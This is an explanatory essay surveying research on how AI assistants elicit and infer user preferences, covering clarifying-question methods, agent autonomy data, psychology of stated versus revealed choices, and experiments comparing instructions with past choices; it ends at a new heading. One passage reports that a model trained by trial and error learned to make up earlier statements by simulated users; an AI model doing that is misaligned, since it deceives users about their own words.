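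In programming, a computer can check whether an answer would change anything by running the alternatives. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, writes several programs for the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. According to *CONTRA* (2026), ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions, while agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary ones. CONTRA adds a filter to keep the key questions. With a limit of five questions, it had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones with all four coding agents tested. Similarly, a personal assistant could draft a calendar for each candidate goal and ask only about the differences between the drafts.

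### Letting a language model choose the questions

The Tuesday calculation requires a list of goals and their probabilities, but a real request includes neither. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2023) describes generative active task elicitation (GATE), a method in which a language model uses its own judgement to choose the question.

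They describe the aim as a trade-off much like the one above:

*α* × (match between the system's predictions and the user's wishes) − *β* × (effort the user puts in)

The numbers *α* and *β* set how much accuracy is worth an extra minute of the user's time, but GATE doesn't calculate this. The researchers told GPT-4 to read the conversation so far and write the most informative question it could, and they ended every conversation after five minutes.

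GPT-4 asked three groups of people different kinds of questions. It asked the first group open questions, such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why. It asked the second group yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked reading about health. For the third group, it made up specific cases, such as the title and summary of an article, and asked whether they would want to read the article.

Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: saying which of 16 articles they would like to read, judging in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which of 54 strings of text looked like valid email addresses. GPT-4 predicted these answers from the conversation and was scored on the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. The researchers tracked how this score improved over the five minutes, so a method that learned quickly did better than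 one that reached the same score later.

For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. In the article task, two further groups labelled real articles instead.

In the article and email tasks, open questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs did, and in the bread task the predictions were about equally good. Open questions also beat labelling real articles. Some of the advantage came from learning faster. On final predictions alone, GATE was still generally ahead, but the difference was not always statistically significant. The researchers concluded that GATE learns quickly and then levels off, after which more questions may not be worthwhile. When the newer GPT-4o made predictions from the same conversations, open questions still did clearly better on articles but fell behind on emails, apparently because GPT-4o put too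 much weight on careless answers.

Participants also rated how mentally demanding the process was. They generally found answering questions easier than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to answer yes or no or judge a case. Open questions gave the most consistent gains in accuracy but saved less effort than these two kinds.

People who wrote paragraphs tended to overestimate how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. In the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant in the email task wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. This fits the experiments in which students listed fewer than half of their objectives. An assistant therefore shouldn't skip a question just because the user is confident in her instructions.

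A language model can also get stuck on one subject. When the researchers tried an open model called Mixtral, one user mentioned loving post-apocalyptic fiction, and the model asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about how running builds resilience in emergencies. An assistant that tracked its uncertainty would have had a reason to change the subject much earlier, because each "no" made another question on the same theme less useful.

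### Starting from what other people want

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, a system that calculates which question to ask a new user about whom the assistant knows nothing. CAPE learns how a person wants an answer written, for example whether they like formal definitions, humour or worked examples. This goal is much narrower than learning why someone wants her Tuesdays free, which makes the method easy to test.

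CAPE works as follows:

1. Before it meets the user, it studies the complete preferences of many other people and learns which ones tend to go together.
2. It describes the new user with a hidden variable *z*, which could stand for the type of person they are, and starts with a prior over its values.
3. For each preference it hasn't asked about, it calculates how much the answer would be expected to reduce its uncertainty, and asks about the best one.
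4. It updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule: *P*(*z* | all answers) ∝ *P*(new answer | *z*) × *P*(*z* | earlier answers).
5. After five questions, it predicts all of the user's preferences, including those it never asked about. A separate language model uses the predictions to write the answer.

In step 3, CAPE can choose a question by its information gain about *z*, calculated with the formula from the Tuesday example with *z* in place of the goal. Alternatively, it can use a simpler rule and ask about whichever preference is most uncertain. The researchers ran preliminary tests to choose between the two rules for each set of tasks.

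In one example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work, and CAPE first asks both whether they like a conversational tone. Based on their answers, it next asks the user who strongly likes it about humour and the user who strongly dislikes it about formal definitions. After five questions, it has found all three preferences that each user cares about.

The researchers tested CAPE on questions about medicine, mathematics, social situations and common sense. In the table, a score of 0 matches the quality of an answer written without knowing anything about the user, and 100 matches one written knowing all of the user's preferences. A second language model scored the answers.

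| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt a small language model to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Train that model by trial and error | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Ask nothing and assume average preferences | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE did far better than a model prompted to ask good questions. This isn't a fair test of questioning skill, because CAPE had learned from other people's complete preferences and the prompted model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had not. A larger model might also ask better questions, although Bose and colleagues cite an earlier test of leading models in which 29% of attempts to find out a user's preferences led to worse answers than not trying.

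The third row of the table shows the result of assuming that the user is average, which requires no questions. This scored 75.5 on average, compared with 80.8 for CAPE. CAPE's five questions therefore raised the score by about five points. That gain may justify asking them before a long medical explanation, but probably not before a quick answer about walking to work.

Only a small part of CAPE's gain came from how it chose its questions. With five questions, it closed 24% of the gap to a fully informed answer when it used its usual selection rule and 21% when it picked at random. It needed six random questions to match the five selected ones. Without information about which preferences go together, CAPE barely improved on the average, however many questions it asked.

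All of the users were simulated and answered briefly and consistently. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users give noisier answers and change their minds. They also found that when the simulated users were more talkative, the model trained by trial and error learned to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulated users accepted them.

The data CAPE needs would also be harder to collect for personal goals, because an assistant would have to know why many other people asked for free afternoons. Even then, if most parents who asked wanted to do the school run, the assistant would start with the wrong idea about a parent who wanted to swim.

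### When the user doesn't know yet

All of these methods assume that the user has an answer to give. Suppose she is worn out by her Tuesdays and hasn't thought about what she would do with the time. If the assistant asks whether Tuesday should stay free of appointments, she might be equally likely to say yes or no, whichever goal she later settles on. If the probability of a yes is 0.5 under each of the three goals, her answer doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, and the information gain is 0 bits.

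Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a training method called DiscoverLLM for situations where users can't yet say what they want. In their example, someone asks an AI system for a personal essay and finds the first draft's tone wrong but can't say why. The system asks what tone they want, and they don't know. One draft is too emotional and the next too distant. The person realises only after seeing both that they want an essay that reveals a lot about them but stays emotionally restrained.

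The researchers represent what a user wants as a tree that runs from vague to specific. "Includes an animal" might branch into "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat". At the start, the simulated user is aware of only the vaguest wants and can't ask for anything more specific. The user can discover a more specific want only after discovering the one above it. This happens when the system asks about the want by name or shows something that satisfies it. Enough near misses can also lead the user to discover it.

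Offering specific options can help when an open question fails, because it is easier to recognise something you want than to come up with it. A user who hasn't thought of a cat won't mention one when asked "What type of pet would you like?", but might choose it when asked "A cat by the fire or a dog in the garden?" Rejecting an option also helps, because if the user says a draft is too emotional, the assistant can rule out everything like it.

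A language model built the trees by taking finished stories, articles and drawings, listing the requirements each one met, and then making the lists progressively vaguer. During training, the system earned one point for every want the simulated user discovered, and lost up to one point if its reply was too long. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to imitate the highest-scoring replies, to prefer better replies to worse ones, or both. They trained one version of Qwen3 further by trial and error.

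In creative writing, that version scored 45.2 for helping users discover what they wanted. Untrained Qwen3 scored 39.0 when simply instructed to do the same, and it wrote about 50% more. The gains varied, and in technical writing the best trained version of Llama did no better than the original. Instructing Llama to help users discover what they wanted lowered its score in drawing from 45.6 to 40.0, because it mainly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer.

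The researchers designed the simulated users to be unable to answer open questions, so these scores can't show that such questions fail with real people. The better evidence is a study in which 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen3. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the conversation at least 7 out of 10, compared with 78% for the original and 72% for the instructed version. With roughly 25 people in each group, the gap between 84% and 78% amounts to one or two people. Some participants said the trained version seemed to anticipate what they were thinking, but others found its options overwhelming.

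An assistant could use the same idea for the Tuesday request by sketching three possible weeks, perhaps one with a gap for the pool, one where work ends at three, and one with added client meetings. The user might reply, "Not the pool, but I like being out by three." She would then have revealed something about her goal that she couldn't have said if asked directly.

Showing options carries the same risks as giving examples in an interview, so the assistant should let the user say what she can before showing any. DiscoverLLM's simulated users can't show whether options create new wants, because they can discover only wants already in the tree and never change their minds.

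### How often agents ask

The best evidence from real use comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%). Claude itself classified the reasons. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

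Experienced users seem to prefer correcting Claude Code to approving each step. Newer users let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it 750 times do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Correcting mistakes afterward makes sense for programmers, who can usually undo a bad change. It may work less well for calendar changes once other people have received the invitations.

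For everyday tasks, the evidence comes from simulated users. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks, such as ordering food or sending an email. A language model played people of different ages and backgrounds, who put the original instructions for each task in their own words and often left things out. The nine models met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the reworded ones.

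The agents could ask up to five questions per task, but they asked only 609 questions across 3,330 attempts, and just 24% of those were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help. It met 42.1% of the requirements in the reworded requests with this rule and 43.4% without it.

More questions couldn't have fixed most of the failures. In 60% of the cases where rewording a request lowered the score, the agent had tried to do what the user asked and got it wrong. Things the user had never mentioned accounted for all the lost points in only 17% of cases. That share was 23% for the simulated older users and 6% for the simulated experts, so a good question may help some people more than others.

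The benchmark probably understates the value of asking, because it scores agents against the original instructions. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask questions even though the instructions were already complete, its score on tasks such as sending an email fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. The simulated users had replied with conditions that weren't in the instructions, so an agent that respected those conditions could lose points for doing what its user wanted.

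### How people react to questions

*Is That Clear?* (2026) tested clarifying questions with human participants. People who answered them felt better understood and more satisfied than people whose assistant didn't ask. They didn't trust the assistant significantly more, and they rated its responses about equally useful, at 5.6 out of 7 with questions and 5.4 without. Checking a response was no more or less demanding, but this result doesn't show how much effort it took to answer the questions.

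People who had answered questions also reported less need to double-check the result. There was little sign in the usefulness ratings that the questions had made the responses much better, so people may have had little reason to check less. Answering a thoughtful question about her Tuesdays may make our user slower to notice if the assistant then moves the wrong meeting.

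## Why people's statements and their choices differ

Even when the assistant asks a well-chosen question, the user may not act in line with her answer. For example, a mother may say she wants to spend Tuesday afternoons with her daughter but accept every late meeting. Whether the assistant should rely on what she says or what she does depends on why the two differ.

### Reasons people can't see

People often don't know what influenced a choice they have just made. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a test in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether it might have mattered.

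In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such tests, learning the related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said things like "My mother uses Tide", which may well have been true but doesn't explain why learning the pair made the expected answer twice as common.

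In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person judged 15 pairs. For three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed, at most 26% of the switches were detected.

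Most people explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised features that only the switched face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Other people described the face they had originally picked, for instance mentioning a smile when the woman in the switched photograph looked solemn.

When an assistant reads its notes back to the user for approval, she may approve them even if they are wrong. If it wrongly says that she would rather give up the team lunch than the budget meeting, she may agree and even supply a reason. She would probably pay more attention to her own week than to a stranger's photograph, but the assistant should still keep her original words so that she can check the notes against them.

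These findings don't show that people are always wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, a shopper could correctly report that one pair seemed better made without knowing that its position made it seem so.

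Outside observers may be no better than people themselves at identifying what influences their choices. Nisbett and Wilson chose their experiments because they expected people to be wrong about what had influenced them, but their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate. An assistant's theory about its user's motives is therefore not necessarily more accurate than her own explanation.

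### Preferences that form when someone asks

Sometimes a person has no preference until someone asks for one, and then irrelevant details can affect the answer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. It also cites evidence that the order of questions affects how people judge their own values.

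People may not notice how much a piece of information has affected them. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, 60 students estimated how people had behaved on average in three experiments. Some of the students first learned how one person had behaved. This information strongly influenced some of their estimates and had no effect on others, but these students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree each time.

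If an assistant asks, "Would you pay £40 for a taxi to get to the school gate on time?", the £40 may influence what the user considers reasonable. If she says yes but later takes the bus, she may not have had a settled preference. The assistant could ask again another day without naming a price, and treat the preference as tentative if the answer changes.

### Lapses, limits and appearances

People also fail to do things they want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who eats most of a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest is hoping someone will take it away. They also cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier. If social media had reliably given them what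 they wanted, stopping should have made them worse off.

Other choices reflect limited options. Our user may accept late meetings because refusing her manager could keep her from being promoted. Her calendar records that she accepted but not what would have happened if she had said no.

Even when people are free to choose, the way someone has arranged the options can affect what they pick, as it did with the stockings. Autoplay, for example, starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Similarly, a weekly meeting stays in the calendar until someone deletes it, so a year of attendance may reflect a single decision.

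The wish to look good can also distort what people say. Nisbett and Wilson discuss experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Latané and Darley asked participants about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and the participants consistently denied that the others had influenced them. They may have been embarrassed to admit it. But people who only heard the experiments described also predicted that bystanders would not affect their own or anyone else's behavior, so the wish to look good is probably not the whole explanation.

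The assistant should respond differently to each of these causes. If our user accepts meetings on impulse, it could suggest waiting an hour before she replies. If she is afraid of her manager, it could help her draft a request for one protected afternoon. If she said she wanted time with her daughter only because it sounded better than wanting to work, the assistant should not interfere with her meetings.

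### How young adults explain the gap

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked Americans aged 18 to 24 why they engaged with news they didn't value. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content at most one coin.

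One study interviewed 20 people whose statements and choices differed and excluded four whose didn't, so it can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are. The 20 gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with those sources significantly more.

Participants largely blamed the algorithms that rank posts. They said that controversy attracts reactions, that platforms earn money by keeping people engaged, and that very active users have too much influence over what everyone sees. One participant liked a single conspiracy theory post and then received many similar ones.

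Ranking algorithms can't explain what participants did in the survey, because the researchers picked the eight posts themselves, though participants may be right about their own feeds. They may have named a cause because it sounded plausible, as the shoppers did with the stockings. Interviewers also encouraged them to think about algorithms by showing them a feed ranked by engagement beside one the participants had built.

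The survey may have created part of the gap, because people were told to react instinctively to the first set of posts but could think about the second. Someone could sincerely want serious news in general and still laugh at a silly post when they have a minute to scroll.

In the interviews, participants built an ideal feed for one of three fictional people, such as an 18-year-old undecided about politics. The researchers used fictional people to reduce the pressure on participants to look good, so the feeds show what participants thought someone else should see, which may differ from what they want for themselves. On average, these feeds were less similar to the engagement-ranked feed than randomly generated feeds were.

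Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so deliberately, because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but they didn't know which news sources were reliable and ended up favouring controversial posts.

### What a choice can show

The feeds those last two participants built would show that they preferred controversy only if the two had known what they were choosing.

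Any preference inferred from a choice depends on assumptions about the person's options, beliefs and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann show how changing the assumption about beliefs can reverse the conclusion. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She decides to stay in, so whoever has the better cards wins the money. She may want to win and think that Bob probably has worse cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he has better ones. Staying in makes sense either way, so her choice alone doesn't show whether she wants to win or lose.

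It might seem that an assistant could solve this problem by watching someone for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it couldn't. They represent a person's behaviour as

*p*(*R*) = *π*

where *π*, the policy, is what the person does in every possible situation. *R*, the reward function, scores how much they want each action in each situation. *p*, the planner, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The assistant sees only *π* and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

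For any *R* at all, there is some *p* that produces exactly the observed behaviour. Even if the assistant could predict everything our user does, all of these explanations would fit:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants |
| The opposite of everything she does | Always picks what she wants least |
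| Time with her daughter | Sensibly, except that she gives in to her manager |
| To avoid her daughter | Reverses her own wish, then acts as in the row above |

Several of these are absurd, and scientists often deal with absurd explanations by choosing the simplest one that fits the evidence, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out both *p* and *R*. They argue that the rule fails here, for the following reasons:

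1. Anyone who has *p* and *R* can apply one to the other and get the behaviour. An explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. The first three explanations in the table need little more than that description. The first, for example, adds only "she wants to do whatever this says she does". They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
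3. The fourth explanation has to specify when she gives in, by how much, and why this counts as a mistake. That takes extra information, so Occam's razor would favour the first three.
4. The fifth explanation is the fourth with the wants reversed twice. This adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't tell us whether she wants to see her daughter or avoid her.

The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, and that people often disagree about what is rational. The other steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which their favourite explanation is very short.

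Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The researchers call these normative assumptions. One might be that a parent who apologises for missing the school run usually wanted to be there. An assistant that assumed this would have good reason to prefer the fourth explanation to the fifth. Other researchers have built systems that assume people have particular biases, such as caring too much about the near future, and then infer both the biases and the preferences from behaviour.

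Asking the user what she wants still requires an assumption, because speech is also behaviour that the assistant has to interpret. It has to assume that she usually means what she says. This is reasonable, although participants in a study by Johansson and colleagues sincerely explained choices they had never made.

A wrong assumption can make an assistant confidently wrong, so it helps if the assistant tells the user what it has assumed. For example, the assistant could say, "I've assumed you accept late meetings because it's hard to say no. Is that right?"

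### Two viewers with the same evening

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and that the forward-looking self's wishes are what the person really wants. They then work out what follows from this.

In their model, a person watches a series of videos. After each one, there is a probability *q* that the forward-looking self is still interested. There is also a probability *p* that the video grips the impulsive self, in which case the person watches the next one automatically. Once the forward-looking self has had enough, the person can leave only when a video fails to grip them. While the interest lasts, each video is worth *v* on average. Watching a video also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time. The averages for one session are:

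Videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Value to the person = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos the person wants, and the second covers the extra ones they watch because they can't stop. If the total value is negative, the forward-looking self doesn't open the app.

In this example, Ana and Ben both watch videos in the evening, and each has *v* = 6 and *W* = 1. The last row of the table shows what would happen if an assistant closed the app after two videos.

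| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of still being interested after a video (*q*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a video grips them (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Videos they want, on average | 10 | 2 |
| Extra videos they watch | 1 | 9 |
| Total videos | 11 | 11 |
| Value of the evening | 49 | 1 |
| Value with a two-video limit | about 9 | about 7 |

Ana would want the assistant to leave her alone or suggest more videos, while Ben would want it to stop him. Recording how many videos they each watch every night for a year wouldn't help the assistant tell them apart, because Ben's values of *p* and *q* are Ana's swapped, and swapping them doesn't change how often a session of any given length occurs.

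An assistant that tried to please Ben by finding more gripping videos would seem to succeed at first, because he would watch for longer. But once *p* rose above about 0.91, the evening would be worth less than nothing to him and he would stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly quit. Their model doesn't assume a greedy company, so the problem can arise even when the only aim is to make people happy.

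A video that is hard to turn off may also be more enjoyable, so gripping content isn't always bad. A long session can be a bad sign even when the user hasn't lost self-control. For example, someone who needs to fix a tap may watch six instructional videos when one short, clear video would have been enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell people like Ana and Ben apart. One is to ask them how long they want to watch and compare that with how long they actually watch. Another is to insert a break, after which Ana would probably carry on but Ben would often leave. If Ben switched on break reminders himself, that would be another clue. Eliminating unwanted viewing shouldn't be the only aim, because never opening the app would achieve that but deprive Ana of an evening she enjoys.

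The model is theoretical, and the researchers didn't test it on real viewers. It assumes that people can accurately predict how much they will get out of a session, and it ignores that watching every night can become a habit. More basically, it assumes that the forward-looking self should decide.

### Which preferences should count

The case for going by choices is strongest for people like Ana. Watching a video takes time, whereas she can say she would rather read without giving anything up. Going by her choices also leaves the assistant no excuse to impose its own idea of a good evening. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that treating choices as preferences is often a good enough approximation, but they point out that failing to reach a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. This is Ben's situation. An assistant could predict every video he would watch without being able to determine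 whether to help him watch it, so the tests of AI agents that compare statements with choices can't settle this question.

An assistant can instead go by people's choices but discount the ones that result from known mistakes. This works well when the person would agree that they had made a mistake. A traveller who buys a non-refundable ticket because she misread the page hasn't shown that she prefers non-refundable tickets, and she would thank an assistant for pointing out the error.

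Correcting for people's mistakes is harder when they disagree about what counts as one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An assistant that corrected their choices would have had to decide who was right, and some participants would have given it different answers before and after hearing the argument.

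A deeper objection is that people may have no complete set of true preferences underneath their mistakes. If we remove the effect of position from the choice of stockings, no preference remains, because the pairs were identical. If we remove the effect of the social security number from the price of the chocolate, the buyer may have no exact price in mind. Ben's wishes at breakfast aren't obviously more truly his than his wishes at ten at night, when he is tired and wants to laugh. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone could describe a person like Ben as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. They side with the forward-looking self, but nothing in his viewing record shows that this is the right choice.

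This objection is convincing for preferences that people make up on the spot. It is weaker if Ben has said for months that he wants to stop after two videos, regrets most of the evenings when he doesn't, and has switched on break reminders himself. The assistant can then ask Ben which of his choices he wants it to follow, without having to work out what a perfectly rational Ben would choose. It may need more than one question to find out what he would want on reflection.

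Ben might ask for a two-video limit that he can lift whenever he likes. At ten at night he would probably lift it, so the assistant should ask him in advance how hard he wants it to be to lift the limit.

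## Whether statements or choices guide an AI agent better

An assistant that can't ask its user about every decision has to rely on what it already knows, usually a mix of what she has said she wants and what she has chosen before. Several research teams have compared these two kinds of evidence. Choices have mostly been the better guide, though often only slightly, and most of the tests measured success in a way that favours choices.

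### Instructions against past choices

In the most direct comparison, the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, an agent given a person's 13 earlier choices predicted 74% of their new choices, and an agent given their written instructions predicted 71%. Participants had a fair chance to write good instructions, because they wrote them after making the 13 choices, could look back at those choices, and had to stay on the page for at least a minute. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and their decisions could determine the participant's bonus, so vague instructions could cost the participant money. Participants didn't know that their new choices would be used to score the agents, so they had one less reason to make those choices match their instructions.

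An agent that knew nothing about the person scored 65%, because people agree about many lotteries. The instructions therefore added six percentage points and the choices added nine.

The lottery questions came in three types. In easy questions, one lottery was clearly better, for example because its average payout was much higher. In hard questions, the two lotteries were close and no simple rule gave the answer. "Behavioural" questions tested whether people break a standard rule of rational choice.

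| Type of question | Agent with choices | Agent with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 95% |
| Behavioural | 70% | 66% |
| Hard | 69% | 66% |

Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as they came from the hard or behavioural questions. Two choices from the easy questions gave only 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. An assistant should likewise learn more from close calls. It would learn little from our user turning down a meeting on Christmas Day, but more from her skipping the budget meeting to go to the team lunch.

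There wasn't much to learn about each person in this experiment. A standard economic model, which mainly estimates how much someone dislikes risk, predicted 75% of the new choices, about as many as the agent that was given choices. What our user wants from her Tuesdays depends on her daughter, her manager and the annual audit, among other things. Her wants would be harder to put into words than an attitude to risk, but they would also take more than two choices to reveal.

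### Why the instructions fell short

Ellis and Huang also had Claude write instructions for each person, based on the same 13 choices. An agent that followed Claude's instructions got 73%, which closed most of the gap. Written instructions can therefore convey nearly as much information as the choices, but people had trouble finding the right words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value", the average payout.

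Claude was summarising choices, so its success doesn't show that people could have described their preferences as well without making choices first. It does suggest that an assistant could draft a description from a user's past choices and let the user correct it. The experiment didn't let anyone correct Claude's draft, so it is unclear how much that would help.

The easy questions suggest another weakness of written instructions. People probably left out what seemed too obvious to mention. Someone might write "go for the highest prize" without adding "unless I'd almost certainly lose". The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight also left out something that seemed obvious.

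Some people also write better instructions than others, even when they all want the same thing. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026), participants wrote instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 for the car elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar one for $22,000, so the agents were dividing $4,000 between them. If they failed to agree, neither side got any of it. Each participant wrote instructions for both a buyer and a seller, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus depended on how much of the money their agents won.

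The results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Participants' personal characteristics accounted for about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about who had instructed them. The text of the instructions accounted for 63%. Using a better AI model made little difference. The researchers call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency".

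Part of that skill is knowing how to bargain, so the experiment doesn't isolate the ability to describe what you want. Still, an assistant that relies on written instructions will probably serve some users much better than others. In the lottery experiment, the advantage of choices over instructions was smaller among people who were more comfortable with AI.

### Which people do better with which source

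In the lottery experiment, the agent with choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this is luck, because there were only 13 test questions, so a single answer changes a person's score by almost eight percentage points.

One difference between participants was less likely to be due to chance. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45. If both chances shrink to a quarter of their size, the options become a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Under the standard theory of rational choice, the person should still choose the $30 option, but many people switch. Ellis and Huang counted how often each participant showed this pattern or a related one, up to a maximum of four times. The two agents were about equally accurate for people who never showed either pattern. Each additional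 instance was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent with instructions but only 2.6 points for the agent with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these patterns have preferences with more parts, which makes them harder to write down.

People were poor judges of which source worked better for them. When participants were asked which agent should decide for them, 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most people picked the agent they believed was better, but they were often wrong. Those who picked the agent with instructions expected it to be more accurate, but on average the other agent was more accurate for them too. An assistant therefore can't determine which source to trust by asking its user.

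The main results were similar with GPT-5.4 in place of Claude, except that the instructions GPT wrote from people's choices led to only 71% accuracy, no better than people's own instructions. GPT's accuracy was 74% when it used the instructions Claude had written.

A real assistant will usually have both kinds of evidence and must handle conflicts between them. The two Claude agents disagreed on 25% of the questions. Each question had only two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. The three-point gap overall therefore means that the choices were right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements and the instructions in about 11. Yet when Claude had both sources, it followed the instructions in 67% of these cases. GPT did so in 49% of the cases where its own two agents disagreed. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to Anthropic's training methods, which put more emphasis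 on goals that users state. Switching to an assistant built on another model could therefore change how much weight a user's instructions get, even if she didn't ask for that change.

### Taste in fiction

Two choices are much less informative when the options are more complicated than lotteries. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people how much they read, why, which genres they enjoyed and which qualities they valued, such as rich characters. Each person then read 100 pairs of roughly 150-word passages and picked the one they preferred from each pair.

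| Evidence about the reader | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 choices | Small language model trained for each reader | 75.8% |
| 90 choices | Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method | about 62% |
| 90 choices condensed into a written profile | Large language model | 61.4% |
| Survey answers and demographics | Large language model | 61.4% |
| Five choices | Large language model | 55–56% |

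The large advantage of choices over statements in the top row is probably exaggerated. The researchers trained that system in ten rounds, scored it on the test pairs after each round, and reported the best score. Each test had only ten pairs, so one lucky answer could raise a score by ten points, and reporting the best of ten rounds tends to favor lucky scores. The logistic regression results, which were not selected this way, were barely better than a language model's results with the survey.

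The survey also beat five choices. Lottery choices can reveal an attitude to risk quickly because researchers designed them to. But two passages of fiction differ in subject, style, period and mood, so a reader who prefers one may be reacting to any of these.

The survey may also understate how useful statements can be, because its questions were about reading in general, such as how many books people read per month. Readers might have provided more useful information by writing instructions for picking passages.

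### What people reward in AI answers

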